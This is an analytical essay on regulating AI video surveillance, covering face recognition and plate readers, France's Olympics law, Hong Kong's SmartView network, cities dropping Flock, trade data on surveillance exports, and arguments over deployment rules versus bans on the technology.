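A dual-use system is much easier to regulate if a buyer can have the accepted function without the harmful one. France tried to arrange this for the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law allowed police, firefighters and transport security staff to use software that detects eight kinds of event in live video, including crowd surges, abandoned objects and a person lying on the ground. Laursen's *A New Olympics Event* quotes the condition that the algorithms "do not process any biometric data" and do not use face recognition.

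Katia Roux of Amnesty International France said that AI camera software could easily enable face recognition and that doing so was "simply a configuration choice", according to NDTV. Matthias Houllier, co-founder of Wintics, whose software the Paris police tested at a Depeche Mode concert, replied that identifying people was "technically excluded" and that the company's algorithms contained no method of doing it.

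Whether Roux is right depends on what the buyer has installed. An event detector of the kind Houllier describes takes in a frame and returns something like "person on the ground, lower left". It has no network to convert a face into a vector and no gallery to compare the vector with, so identifying the person would require installing another program, not just changing a setting. Other products include face recognition and let the customer switch it off, and Roux's phrase is accurate for these. The investigative outlet Disclose reported in 2023 that French police had been using one such product, BriefCam, for years.

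An inspector could tell the two kinds of product apart by checking which models are on the servers. That would settle the dispute about Wintics, but not the one about the network, where Roux has a stronger case. Once a city has put up cameras, connected them to a control room and paid for storage, it has done most of the expensive work. It can then add face recognition by buying software and perhaps some extra computing power.

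Hong Kong followed this sequence. Its police launched SmartView in 2024 and activated face recognition on 16 November 2026, according to an AFP report in Blick, *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026). The police did not have to install a new set of cameras first.

Roux also made this broader argument, telling Context in *Paris prepares for Olympics with new tech* that the Games were "paving the way to even more intrusive systems such as facial recognition". That is a prediction about politics, which one supplier's code cannot refute. The French law addressed part of the problem by also forbidding operators to link the software automatically with other processing of personal data. This clause restricts what operators do with the video, whereas Houllier's assurance concerned only what his company had built into its software.

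### What drives the spread

Open models are the hardest cause of this spread for a government to reverse. Anyone can download the model weights that developers publish, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies, whereas a vendor can cut off a customer who misuses an online service. A single consumer graphics card can run the small vision-language models that Cavasin and colleagues tested on surveillance footage, and free face recognition software is also easy to find.

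Cheap cameras also help the technology spread. Many agencies already own them, and China's shrinking domestic market gives Chinese camera makers more reason to look for buyers abroad.

Police demand is strong because officers dislike reviewing footage. According to The Standard, Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung of the Hong Kong police said that reviewing it takes huge amounts of manpower and time, and that AI would give the force "thousands of eyes" around the clock. Police purchases can also improve the product. Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) draws on their earlier finding that Chinese firms with police contracts gained access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train their software. Those firms then developed more products and became more likely to export.

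Vendors that let their customers share records also benefit from network effects, because the service becomes more valuable as more customers join. If a town with 20 plate readers joins a scheme in which 500 similar towns share their records, it pays for 20 readers and can search the records of about 10,000 more. A rival vendor could offer a better camera at a lower price and still lose the sale because it has no other towns to connect.

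Data sharing can also drive customers away. American towns have been leaving Flock over concerns that federal immigration officials can access its data, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). The more agencies can search a town's records, the harder it is for the town to know who is searching them and why.

The evidence for subsidised exports is weaker. China subsidises its AI companies generously at home and may also subsidise sales to friendly governments, but Beraja and colleagues had no data to test whether it does. They did test whether countries that receive Chinese aid are more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and found no sign that they are.

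### The international trade in face recognition

Beraja and colleagues compiled 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. They started with sources gathered by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then searched surveillance companies' websites and press coverage. Research assistants checked every deal that software identified.

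China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. About 85% of the deals came from countries other than China. For projects labelled "smart city", China had 158 deals and Germany 124. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
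|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries. They are richer and buy more advanced technology overall, so Beraja and colleagues compared each country's surveillance AI trade with its trade in other advanced goods, such as those linked to robotics and genomics. By this measure, weak democracies and autocracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, and China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to them than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such pattern.

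Most worryingly, weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unusually high unrest. A typical-sized increase in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of about 7 to 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The researchers found no similar pattern in mature democracies, or for imports of other advanced goods or US surveillance AI. The result fits their earlier finding that Chinese police bought more face recognition after local protests. However, the estimates are only just distinguishable from chance.

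Countries that bought the cameras during unrest also tended to have less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the cameras caused this. They suggest that a government tightening its control may buy surveillance technology and undermine elections as part of the same effort. Imports of Chinese arms also rose in years of unrest, and countries that bought American surveillance AI saw a similar but less certain decline in election quality, which both support this explanation.

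They also report that only one of 21 non-democracies with high imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. This is weak evidence that imports matter, because if they made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

The data have other limits. They cover announced deals, not cameras, and include the contract's value for only about 5% of deals. Some deals may not involve face recognition. One example is an Israeli "digital intelligence" sale that helped Brazil's federal police seize a drug smuggler's assets. American companies might also avoid publicising sales to autocracies, although excluding the United States left the comparison between China and the rest of the world much the same.

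Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced restrictions on their own sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. China's sales already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies before 2018, though somewhat less strongly, so these restrictions do not explain the pattern. The restrictions also do not seem to have left buyers short of suppliers.

### American restrictions on Chinese suppliers

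The United States has gone much further with Hikvision, Dahua and the face recognition company SenseTime. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put all three on its Entity List, along with other Chinese companies and police bodies, because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell them chips, software and other controlled goods. The listing did not restrict the three companies' own sales.

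Other American rules limited their customers and investors. Congress's ban on federal purchases from Hikvision and Dahua took effect in August 2019. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving their new video surveillance equipment for the American market, although models it had already approved could stay on sale. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and listed before the end of the month.

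The companies adapted in different ways. Hikvision said in 2019 that it could replace most of its American components with parts from other suppliers. Dahua sold its American subsidiary in 2024. SenseTime moved into generative AI, which brought in almost two-thirds of its revenue in 2024. The table gives each company's total revenue in billions of yuan, as reported in its own accounts.

| Company | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
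|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 57.7 | 92.5 | 60% rise |
| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.2 | 23% rise |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 3.8 | 25% rise |

These totals include non-surveillance products. SenseTime's revenue in 2024 was well below its 2021 peak of 4.7 billion yuan, and Hikvision's revenue growth slowed from almost 16% in 2019 to less than 4% in 2024. American restrictions may explain some of the slowdown, but Chinese local governments were also short of money, and revenue figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

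The restrictions closed much of the American market to Hikvision and Dahua and made some components harder to get. Both companies stayed in business, and Chinese police still had face recognition. The number of cameras in the United States did not obviously fall, because agencies could buy from other suppliers. The restrictions did not stop the spread of face recognition, but that is less of a failure if their purpose was to keep Chinese equipment out of government buildings or to avoid contributing to repression in Xinjiang.

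### Cancellations in America and expansion in Hong Kong

Two developments in 2026 suggest that governments can limit the spread of at least the cameras themselves.

*Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) cites figures from the campaign group Secure Justice showing that 214 American cities and counties had dropped Flock's plate readers between 2021 and the end of August, 90 of them in August. The American Civil Liberties Union had counted just over 55 localities in the year to mid-July. Most of the difference comes from August and from the longer period that Secure Justice covers.

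Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations, so "dropped" covers all three. Some of the suspensions could be temporary. The tracker usually dates each decision by the vote or announcement, which may come before anyone switches off a camera.

Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock readers in August and announced that it would not hire another company to replace them (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). If each of the 214 places that have left Flock had as many readers as Tempe, they would have had about 7,000 in total, or roughly 6% of the more than 120,000 that Flock operates. The true figure could be quite different, since those places include Los Angeles and many small towns.

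Hong Kong, by contrast, is expanding its SmartView camera network. The first phase covered places with high crime and heavy foot traffic. The police aim to add 20,000 cameras a year to reach the planned 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard. The full network would have about one camera for every 125 residents, not counting the many private cameras. The expansion would add around 50,000 cameras, about seven times the estimate for all the American cancellations, although this compares street cameras with plate readers.

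The network's stated purposes are also broad. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the police told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that they designed the network to safeguard national security as well as to prevent and investigate crime. A system that can find a lost child in a crowd can also search for someone suspected of a political offence. Such a search would not be function creep, because the police have included national security among the network's purposes from the start.

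Deployments clearly respond to policy, since politicians and officials in both Tempe and Hong Kong decided how many cameras there would be. Tempe switched its readers off even though it had the money and a willing supplier. Hong Kong's expansion is a government programme with annual targets, which a different government could have made smaller or never begun.

A city that stops using a technology does not stop it from spreading. When Tempe ended its contract, plate-reading software remained just as available and no more expensive, and the city could buy it again next year. The same is true of face recognition in cities that have banned their own police from using it. Policy can still slow the spread of a capability that depends on something scarce, such as advanced chips, or that developers have not yet released. It is too late to do this for face recognition and plate reading, which dozens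 of companies sell and which run on ordinary hardware.

The American figures would be weak evidence of falling deployment if most towns were only changing suppliers. Centers warns that Flock "isn't the only game in town", and Secure Justice's list records what each agency ended but not what it bought afterwards. Measuring the fall in deployment would require counting the readers still working in each place, whichever company made them. Even that count would not capture residents' full exposure, since a driver from Tempe may still pass plate readers in the next city or in a private car park.

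## The argument for regulating deployment

When Tempe switched off its plate readers, plate-reading software stayed on sale. People who want the law to govern deployment and leave the technology alone start from that difference. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI-analysed cameras have many uses that most people accept.
2. Governments cannot keep the technology from harmful users at an acceptable cost.
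3. The harm depends on who uses a system, on whom and with what consequences.
4. Outsiders can see deployments and find out who is responsible for them.
5. Law can bind whoever deploys a system, including the state.

The premises about uses, cost and harm are reasons not to restrict the technology, while those about visibility and law are reasons to expect deployment rules to work. Without the last two, the argument would show only that restriction is a bad idea, and people would be left with no protection.

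### Accepted uses and the cost of restriction

Daniel Castro, vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave Congress a typical list of accepted uses for facial recognition. It included unlocking phones, securing homes, speeding up airport queues, preventing bank fraud and making sure hospital patients get the right treatment (ITIF, *Congress Should Support, Not Hinder Commercial Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2020).

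Critics can answer that hardly anyone objects to uses such as unlocking a phone with one's face. The phone only checks whether the person holding it is its owner, so a legislature could allow that and still ban software that identifies strangers in a crowd.

Some accepted uses need the same function that critics want to ban. ITIF's *California Should Block Facial Recognition Bill* (2019) mentions abducted children, missing elderly people and victims of human trafficking. A search for a lost man with dementia works the same way as a search for a dissident. A law can distinguish unlocking a phone from searching a crowd by describing what the software does, but to allow the search for the lost man and forbid the search for the dissident, it must specify who may search for whom.

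This reasoning does not apply to the few components with no accepted use, such as a classifier for Uyghur faces. A government could ban those and still regulate ordinary face recognition according to how it is deployed.

Face recognition technology is hard to restrict because free versions exist and ordinary computers can run them. Chinese police still have it despite American export controls. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank that studies security policy, goes further and says that stopping the development of face recognition would require stopping the development of AI. That is an exaggeration, because a country could ban the sale of face recognition software and still build chatbots.

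A restriction on the technology could still be useful even if some users got around it. A town with 30 police officers will not build a search tool from downloaded models. It will buy one that comes with installation and support, so a ban on sales would stop most small forces. But the ban would have the least effect on national governments, which employ engineers and can do the most damage. In the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects open models to match today's leading ones within about a year. A government that every leading AI company had turned away could then run an open model good enough to describe what a camera feed shows. The small town would lose a tool for finding missing people, although its council could already have refused to buy the system.

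Someone can accept the argument for regulating deployment for cameras and reject it for other technologies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports export controls on advanced chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also proposes that the US government should be able to block the release of AI models that fail tests for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. For surveillance, which is not one of the four, he proposes a rule on use that would stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies and analysing it.

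### Harm before anyone runs a search

The claim that harm depends on use is most plausible when two operators have identical equipment and only one uses it to look for protesters. But some harm can occur before anyone runs a search, because people who know that a network could identify them may stay away from a demonstration, regardless of who is on the watchlist.

Patel also doubts that the technology is neutral, even though he favours regulating its use. He thinks AI amplifies whatever authority people and institutions already have, so governments, which start with a monopoly on force, gain the most. He does not expect citizens to be able to use AI to check the state as effectively as the state can use it to watch them.

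Defenders of deployment rules can answer both points, because deployment begins long before a search. It includes putting up cameras, connecting them and storing what they record, and a law can forbid any of these. A city could ban its police from connecting to private cameras, or require them to delete the record of every number plate that does not match a list of stolen cars. These rules would limit what the police are able to do as well as what they are allowed to do.

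Regulating deployment can mean strict regulation. If the mere existence of a camera network deters protest, rules about searches are not enough, and some networks should not exist.

### Whether law can bind the state

Many deployments are easy to see, whereas downloading a model leaves no comparable public trace. Cameras hang in the street, and police departments issue tenders. Reporters learned from such tenders that Chinese police wanted systems that could recognise Uyghurs.

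The software behind a camera is much harder to see than the camera itself, as the French police's long-unreported use of BriefCam showed. A legislature can require agencies to publish their purchases and log their searches. The premise that deployments are visible therefore depends partly on the law, and it is only as strong as the claim that law can bind the state.

The argument depends most on the claim that rules can bind officials. If lawmakers could withhold some component with little loss, they could add a technology restriction and keep their deployment rules. But if officials can ignore the rules, regulating deployment does not protect people from the users they have most reason to fear.

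Patel cites the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the US government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used the law to collect records of nearly every phone call in America, on the theory that some might prove useful one day. The programme ran for years with the approval of a secret court. Patel therefore thinks it would be naive to accept the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal, since no government will call its own programme mass surveillance.

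Officials can also expand surveillance while obeying every rule through the kind of small steps that *Privacy Nicks* describes. A police force that lawfully added ten cameras a month would have 1,200 more after ten years, and each month's addition might seem too small for anyone to object to.

The usual reply is that a technology restriction is also a law, which the same state would have to write and enforce. A government that evades limits on its own police would probably also exempt them from a ban on owning the software. But the fact that restrictions share this problem does not show that deployment rules solve it. The drop in Detroit's face recognition searches suggests that such rules can work, but Detroit's police answer to courts they do not control, and a secret police force may not.

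The legal scholar Barry Friedman argues that the US Constitution already forbids agencies to collect digital data in bulk about people they do not suspect, unless a legislature has authorised and regulated the practice. He says courts should strike down any collection that lacks this legislative basis. He describes the argument as novel, so it is a proposal for how judges should read the Constitution, not an account of what they have held. If they adopted it, the police would need a legislature's authorisation before building a network, and opponents would no longer have to notice the network and campaign for a ban.

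### Industrialisation or the bomb

Patel proposes two kinds of law. The first would ban specific destructive end uses of AI, such as cyber attacks, that would be unacceptable if a human carried them out. The second would limit the government's own uses of AI, such as building a surveillance state.

He needs those other laws because his test for destructive uses does not catch mass surveillance, which consists of acts that are unobjectionable when one officer does them once. A law on camera networks therefore has to limit scale, for instance by capping how large watchlists may be, how long police may keep records or how many networks they may join.

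The proposal answers people who compare AI with nuclear weapons. One of them, the technology writer Ben Thompson, argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. Industrialisation also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies responded by banning and regulating particular weapons rather than handing every factory to the state.

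He says his disagreement with people like Thompson depends on how many companies will be able to build powerful AI. He expects many. If only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would not want that company to be private. Video analytics easily meets his condition that many companies can build the technology, because dozens already sell face recognition.

The comparison with industrialisation is also weaker because factories did not, in general, help governments watch their citizens, and Patel believes that AI does. At the end of his essay, he returns to the bomb and hopes for a norm against AI-powered mass surveillance like the one against using nuclear weapons that followed the Second World War. That norm suits his argument because it is about use, but governments have never relied on it alone. They have also tightly controlled the materials and equipment needed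 to make a bomb.

Patel admits he kept changing his mind while writing. He especially worries that a government could stretch phrases such as "threats to national security" to punish a company whose model refuses to help with surveillance. That worry is a stronger argument against technology restrictions, which give officials power over suppliers, than against deployment rules that limit what officials themselves may do.

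### Groups that prefer regulation to bans

Castro has made a similar case about face recognition since at least 2019. When San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology, he called for "safeguards on the use of technology rather than prohibitions" (ITIF, *San Francisco Bans City Use of Facial Recognition Tech Tools*, 2019). Later that year he welcomed a Senate bill to restrict police use as an alternative to bans and moratoriums (ITIF, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill Restricting Police Use of Facial Recognition*, 2019).

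But ITIF has also opposed rules about use. In March 2019, two senators proposed a law that would have required companies to get people's consent before using face recognition to identify or track them. In ITIF's *Proposed Facial Recognition Law Misguided, Says Leading Tech Policy Think Tank* (2019), Castro called it "too much, too soon". He also opposed California's plan to keep face recognition out of police body cameras, which would have left everyone else free to use it. Castro's real objection is to prohibition, even when it applies to only one kind of user. ITIF's funders include technology companies, which have an interest in keeping the market open.

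The French company XXII has a more direct interest, because it sells video analytics to cities. In an article on about:intel, it argues that there is no point in prohibiting the software and that regulation can prevent abuse. It admits that mission creep is possible, such as a city selling data on people's movements to shops. It also says that designers build in safeguards but customers are responsible for using the tool wisely. This view suits a vendor, because if the law puts every duty on the operator, the company that sold the system bears no legal responsibility when a customer misuses it.

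These groups' interests are a good reason to check whether someone who says "regulate, don't ban" supports any particular regulation. Those interests do not make their arguments wrong, and Patel, who does not sell cameras, reaches a similar conclusion.

### Naming a technology or staying neutral

A legislature that has decided to regulate deployment must still decide how broadly to word the rule. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, use the example of a park rule that could forbid AK-47s, guns, weapons or any activity that might hurt others. Lawyers call the narrow wordings technology-specific and the broad ones technology-neutral. The table shows which methods would be covered by narrower and broader wordings of a ban on police following people without a warrant.

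| What the police may not use | Face | Gait | Clothing | Phone signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biometric identification | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Software that follows people on video | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any automated means of following people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last wording will stay relevant longest but is the least clear. A court would have to decide, for example, whether it covers an ankle tag on someone released on bail.

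Many lawyers treat technology neutrality as the obvious choice. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, disputes this for surveillance laws in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), where he answers three common arguments for it.

Supporters of neutrality want consistency. They say, for example, that a terrorist's phone call should not get more protection because it travelled by cable rather than satellite. Ohm agrees that the law should treat similar technologies alike, but says it should also treat different ones differently. A laptop holds far more of a traveller's private life than a pad of paper, so a border officer's power to read the pad need not extend to the laptop.

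Another argument is that laws written for specific technologies go out of date. Ohm answers that technology-neutral laws avoid gaps by covering technologies the legislature never examined. A 1994 statute required American telecommunications carriers to make their networks easy for the police to tap. Congress was thinking mainly of digital telephone switches, but it wrote the law in general terms, and in 2005 regulators extended it to broadband and internet calls.

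Finally, Ohm answers the objection that legislators do not understand technology well enough to write specific rules. He replies that vague wording leaves the decisions to the agencies that carry out the surveillance, and that those agencies have a long record of expanding it. His example is the law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. In 2001 Congress replaced "numbers dialed" with a much broader phrase that included "signaling information". According to Izant (2016), Congress had not foreseen devices that imitate a phone mast and let police collect a phone's location themselves. In its 2005 surveillance manual, the Justice Department used the broader wording to bring these devices under the pen register law.

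Specific wording, by contrast, creates what Ohm calls a technology sunset. A law that names a technology stops applying when people switch to another, and the agencies must go back to the legislature. He thinks the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would still regulate surveillance in the meantime, and that its unclear case law would make government lawyers hesitate before approving anything new.

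That safety net is much weaker for cameras, because American police have long been free to watch people in public. How specific the wording should be also depends on whether a law permits surveillance or prohibits it. If a law permits "automated analysis of video", the police could add gait recognition without asking anyone, which is the danger Ohm describes. They could also add it if the law instead prohibits "face recognition", because that wording is too narrow. Ohm's reasoning therefore supports specific permissions, but broad wording is usually safer for prohibitions on cameras.

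His approach also depends on legislatures updating their laws. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) says that parts of the main American statute on police access to communications data, passed in 1986, are decades out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly against writing new statutes for each technological threat, and notes that members of a single Congress proposed more than 150 federal bills on AI. It recommends letting general law adapt, partly because legislators know little about where AI is going and large companies can shape the rules in their own favour. General law has had few rules on filming in public, though, so this advice is less useful for camera networks than for injuries or fraud, where courts already have rules to adapt.

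Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a trade-off, because a law should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough for people to know what it requires. The right balance depends on the purpose of the law, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret the text. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules, placing them at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically.

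For cameras, a statute could prohibit all automated identification and tracking of people in public unless a schedule allowed it. The schedule would name each permitted technique, its permitted purposes and the highest acceptable rate of false alerts. If a minister alone could add techniques such as gait recognition, the police would still have the broad permission the schedule was meant to prevent, so Ohm's reasoning suggests that the legislature should vote on each addition.

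### Three rules that are hard to classify

A law like San Francisco's ban on police use of face recognition regulates deployment. It applies to the city's own agencies and does not restrict developers, shops or phone owners, although people on both sides often speak of cities "banning the technology". CSIS's *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology* describes a complete ban as the most draconian of the American restrictions. Because the law specifically names face recognition, the police could still track someone by other features, such as their coat.

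Such a ban is as strict for police as a technology restriction, because it rules out searches for missing people as well as protesters. But it is easier to reverse. Virginia adopted one of the strictest American bans in 2021 and decided to lift it the following year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it*. The software had stayed on the market, so lifting the ban did not require rebuilding an industry.

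Some companies copy photographs from the internet without asking and turn them into a gallery that can identify almost anyone. *Focusing Privacy Law* (Ohm, 2025) distinguishes use-focused laws, which govern particular uses of information, from sensitivity-focused laws, which protect a category of information whoever handles it, as Illinois does for fingerprints and face vectors. A ban on scraping faces is a technology restriction if it forbids anyone to build such a gallery, whatever they mean to do with it. It restricts only one source of photographs, because police could still search their own custody photographs.

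Someone who favours deployment rules could consistently support this ban. Most accepted uses of face recognition, such as unlocking a phone or finding a missing person whose family has supplied a picture, do not need a scraped gallery. The hardest exception is identifying an unknown trafficking victim, whose face may appear on social media but not in police records.

A chip can blur every face before the video leaves the camera. A law that requires manufacturers to build this into every camera they sell restricts the technology, since it applies to a farmer filming a barn as much as to the police, whereas a law that requires only operators of street cameras to switch blurring on regulates deployment.

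In a mixed version, the camera would encrypt the original faces and a court would hold the key. The duty would fall on manufacturers, but its purpose would be to make the police get permission before identifying anyone. This might protect people better than an ordinary rule on searches, because an officer could not break it just by typing in a name. It would not hide people's clothing or gait, and it would be hard to combine with live recognition, which needs access to every face at once.

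### When to legislate

Lawmakers who regulate a technology early have to guess what it will do, but if they wait, they may no longer be able to control it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, from *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that its effects become clear only as people deploy it widely and build their routines around it, by which time it is expensive to change.

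The dilemma is worse for technology restrictions than for deployment rules, because a city can still switch off a camera network after the software has spread. Switching it off gets harder once detectives rely on it and the police have planned their budget around needing fewer staff.

Several American cities legislated on face recognition very early. CSIS's *Getting the Balance Right with Facial Recognition* notes that many of the places that banned it around 2019 were not using it. Those bans had little effect on the police at the time. Supporters argued partly that the software was flawed, but its accuracy has since improved enormously. They also feared mass surveillance, and that concern is stronger now because accurate software makes such surveillance easier. A law based on a technology's current defects will lose its justification when engineers fix them.

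There is a respectable case for waiting. Crootof and Ard warn that precaution can also do harm and give the example of food irradiation, which American regulators treated cautiously although it might have prevented many deaths from bacterial infection. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) criticises writers who use the dilemma to justify regulating technologies before they reach the public. Amodei took a middle course on AI in 2023 and 2024. He thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers, so he supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The equivalent for camera networks would be to require a public register of systems and searches first, then set limits once the register had shown how agencies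 used the systems.

But some regulatory mistakes are easier to correct than others. Crootof and Ard point out that makers of a safe technology have a strong reason to prove that a restriction is mistaken, while the people harmed by a wrongly permitted technology may be too scattered to organise. A camera company that loses a contract is likely to lobby, but the thousands of people who walk past a camera each have little reason to attend a council meeting. This is a reason to set limits before a camera network is installed.

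Governments already know enough about plate readers and face recognition to set binding limits. They have much less evidence about searching footage with vision-language models, but many agencies have not yet bought these tools, so rules would be easier to introduce now than later. Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting a technology's effects and more about keeping decisions easy to correct. A council could follow this advice by signing one-year contracts and requiring a new vote before the police add face recognition to cameras they bought to count traffic.

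## The argument for restricting the technology

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, have argued since 2018 for a complete ban on face recognition, rather than letting councils vote on whether to add it. The ban would bind private companies as well as the police. Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine* quotes their view that human flourishing depends on such a ban.

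### Why faces are different

Supporters of restricting the technology argue that people can't easily hide their faces, and that a camera can record a face from far away, which no scanner can do with a fingerprint. Governments already hold named photographs of most adults, taken for driving licences, so a state that wants to identify strangers in the street needs little more than cameras and software. Number plates are also visible from a distance and listed in a state register, but drivers can avoid being identified by them if they leave their cars at home.

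Hartzog and Selinger call what people lose "obscurity", the protection someone has when information about them is hard to find or interpret. A woman walking into a clinic is visible to the whole street, but hardly anyone there knows her name. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls face recognition the most dangerous surveillance tool ever invented, because it destroys obscurity while people get used to losing it and American law does little to protect it.

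The two object even to harmless uses because they think people get used to face scans, an idea they also developed in *Privacy Nicks*. Unlocking a phone with a face hurts nobody, but they think it makes a face scan at the airport seem normal, then one at a concert, and eventually one on every street. They oppose an exception for emergencies for the same reason.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hong Kong went from installing police cameras to running face recognition on them in about two years, but the police made that decision, so it is weak evidence of what residents had got used to. In the United States, people had been unlocking phones with their faces for well over a year when San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition. Many of the towns that dropped Flock's plate readers had used them for years. People sometimes get used to surveillance and sometimes turn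 against it, so Hartzog's claim that American law makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable" is too strong.

Hartzog, in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, also argues that the benefits people most often cite would require oppressive surveillance everywhere. The Croydon pilot is evidence against this, since the police made 173 arrests using cameras at two ends of one high street that were switched on for about 100 hours. His argument is stronger for missing people. A man with dementia could be anywhere in the city, so a system that reliably finds him has to cover all of it.

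Hartzog and Selinger expected the software to do more harm as it became more accurate, because more organisations would want to use it. That part of their case has held up well. Many early opponents objected instead that the software made too many mistakes.

### Whether anyone can consent

Many proposed rules would allow face recognition where people agree to it. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) argue that nobody can validly agree to face surveillance. They build on work by the legal scholar Nancy Kim, who prioritises the autonomy of both individuals and society and accounts for how badly people judge complicated choices.

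Individuals cannot know the risks of having their faces scanned. A shopper who accepts a scan in return for a discount cannot find out which databases the face vector will end up in, or what software will be able to do with it in ten years. Even a fully informed shopper can decide only for themselves. If nine out of ten customers enrol, the shop has a strong reason to install cameras at each door, and the tenth customer has to walk past them too. Refusing does not prevent a scan, because a live system has to measure a face before it can tell whether its owner agreed.

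This is a convincing case against relying on consent, and in particular against treating a scan as voluntary because there is a sign on a lamp post, but it is a much weaker case for a ban. Police who scan a high street rely on their legal powers rather than on consent. A legislature could reject consent as a justification and still permit searches for a named person with a judge's approval. Hartzog and Selinger reply that warrants bind only officials and leave companies and neighbours free to watch people and pass the results to the police, but a statute can bind companies as well.

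Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of consent even for verification, such as unlocking a phone. Here their argument depends almost entirely on the prediction about normalisation, because the owner can choose a passcode instead and no bystander has to be scanned.

### Thalidomide, plutonium and slower development

European campaigners compare face recognition in public places with toxic chemicals. An essay on about:intel explains the thinking behind campaigns such as Reclaim Your Face. It argues that some uses of chemicals and medicines, such as thalidomide for morning sickness and some asbestos compounds, are too harmful for any safeguard to make acceptable. The essay puts remote face recognition in the same category, arguing that the technology's whole purpose is to end anonymity.

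The essay also argues that a ban would be easier to enforce than current EU law. That law already forbids companies and public bodies to process biometric data in most circumstances, yet campaigners and regulators keep finding new cases after stopping others, for instance in French schools and Dutch supermarkets. Under a ban, an inspector would only have to find the software, whereas the regulator now also has to judge whether each use was necessary and proportionate.

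But the comparison with thalidomide supports a ban only on some uses of a technology. Doctors still prescribe the drug, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and a type of blood cancer. Europe forbids giving it for morning sickness. The essay likewise asks for a ban on "specific uses", so the European campaign is for a very strict deployment rule, part of which the EU has since adopted.

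Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, wants to control the technology itself as strictly as nuclear waste. He argues that it is dangerous, racialises people and has few legitimate uses. The analogy fails on control, because a face recognition model is a file that anyone can copy. Plutonium comes from reactors, which are few and hard to hide, and a thief has to carry it away.

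Schneier and Penney ask for less in their July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, where they write that bans on face recognition and other identification technology "can slow development". They would combine bans with limits on how long anyone may keep data, rules against the most invasive uses of AI, and reforms to break up powerful alliances between governments and technology companies. Their proposal partly answers the objection that the software is already everywhere. If a ban delays a city's network by five years, residents get at least one more election in which to stop it, and limits on data would still apply if the ban failed. However, Schneier and Penney do not say who the bans should apply to. A ban on police use would slow deployment much more than development, because developers have many other customers.

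### A network that outlives its rules

The argument from standing capacity is that a camera network should be stopped before it exists, because a later government could loosen the rules on its use. Suppose a city runs its cameras under strict rules, with short watchlists, a judge's approval for every search and deletion after a week. A new government could quickly change all of these rules without installing anything. If it had to build the network first, it would need years of tenders, construction and budget votes, which would give opponents time to object.

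The risk accumulates over the life of the equipment. If the chance of such a change were 2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one within 30 years would be about 45%.

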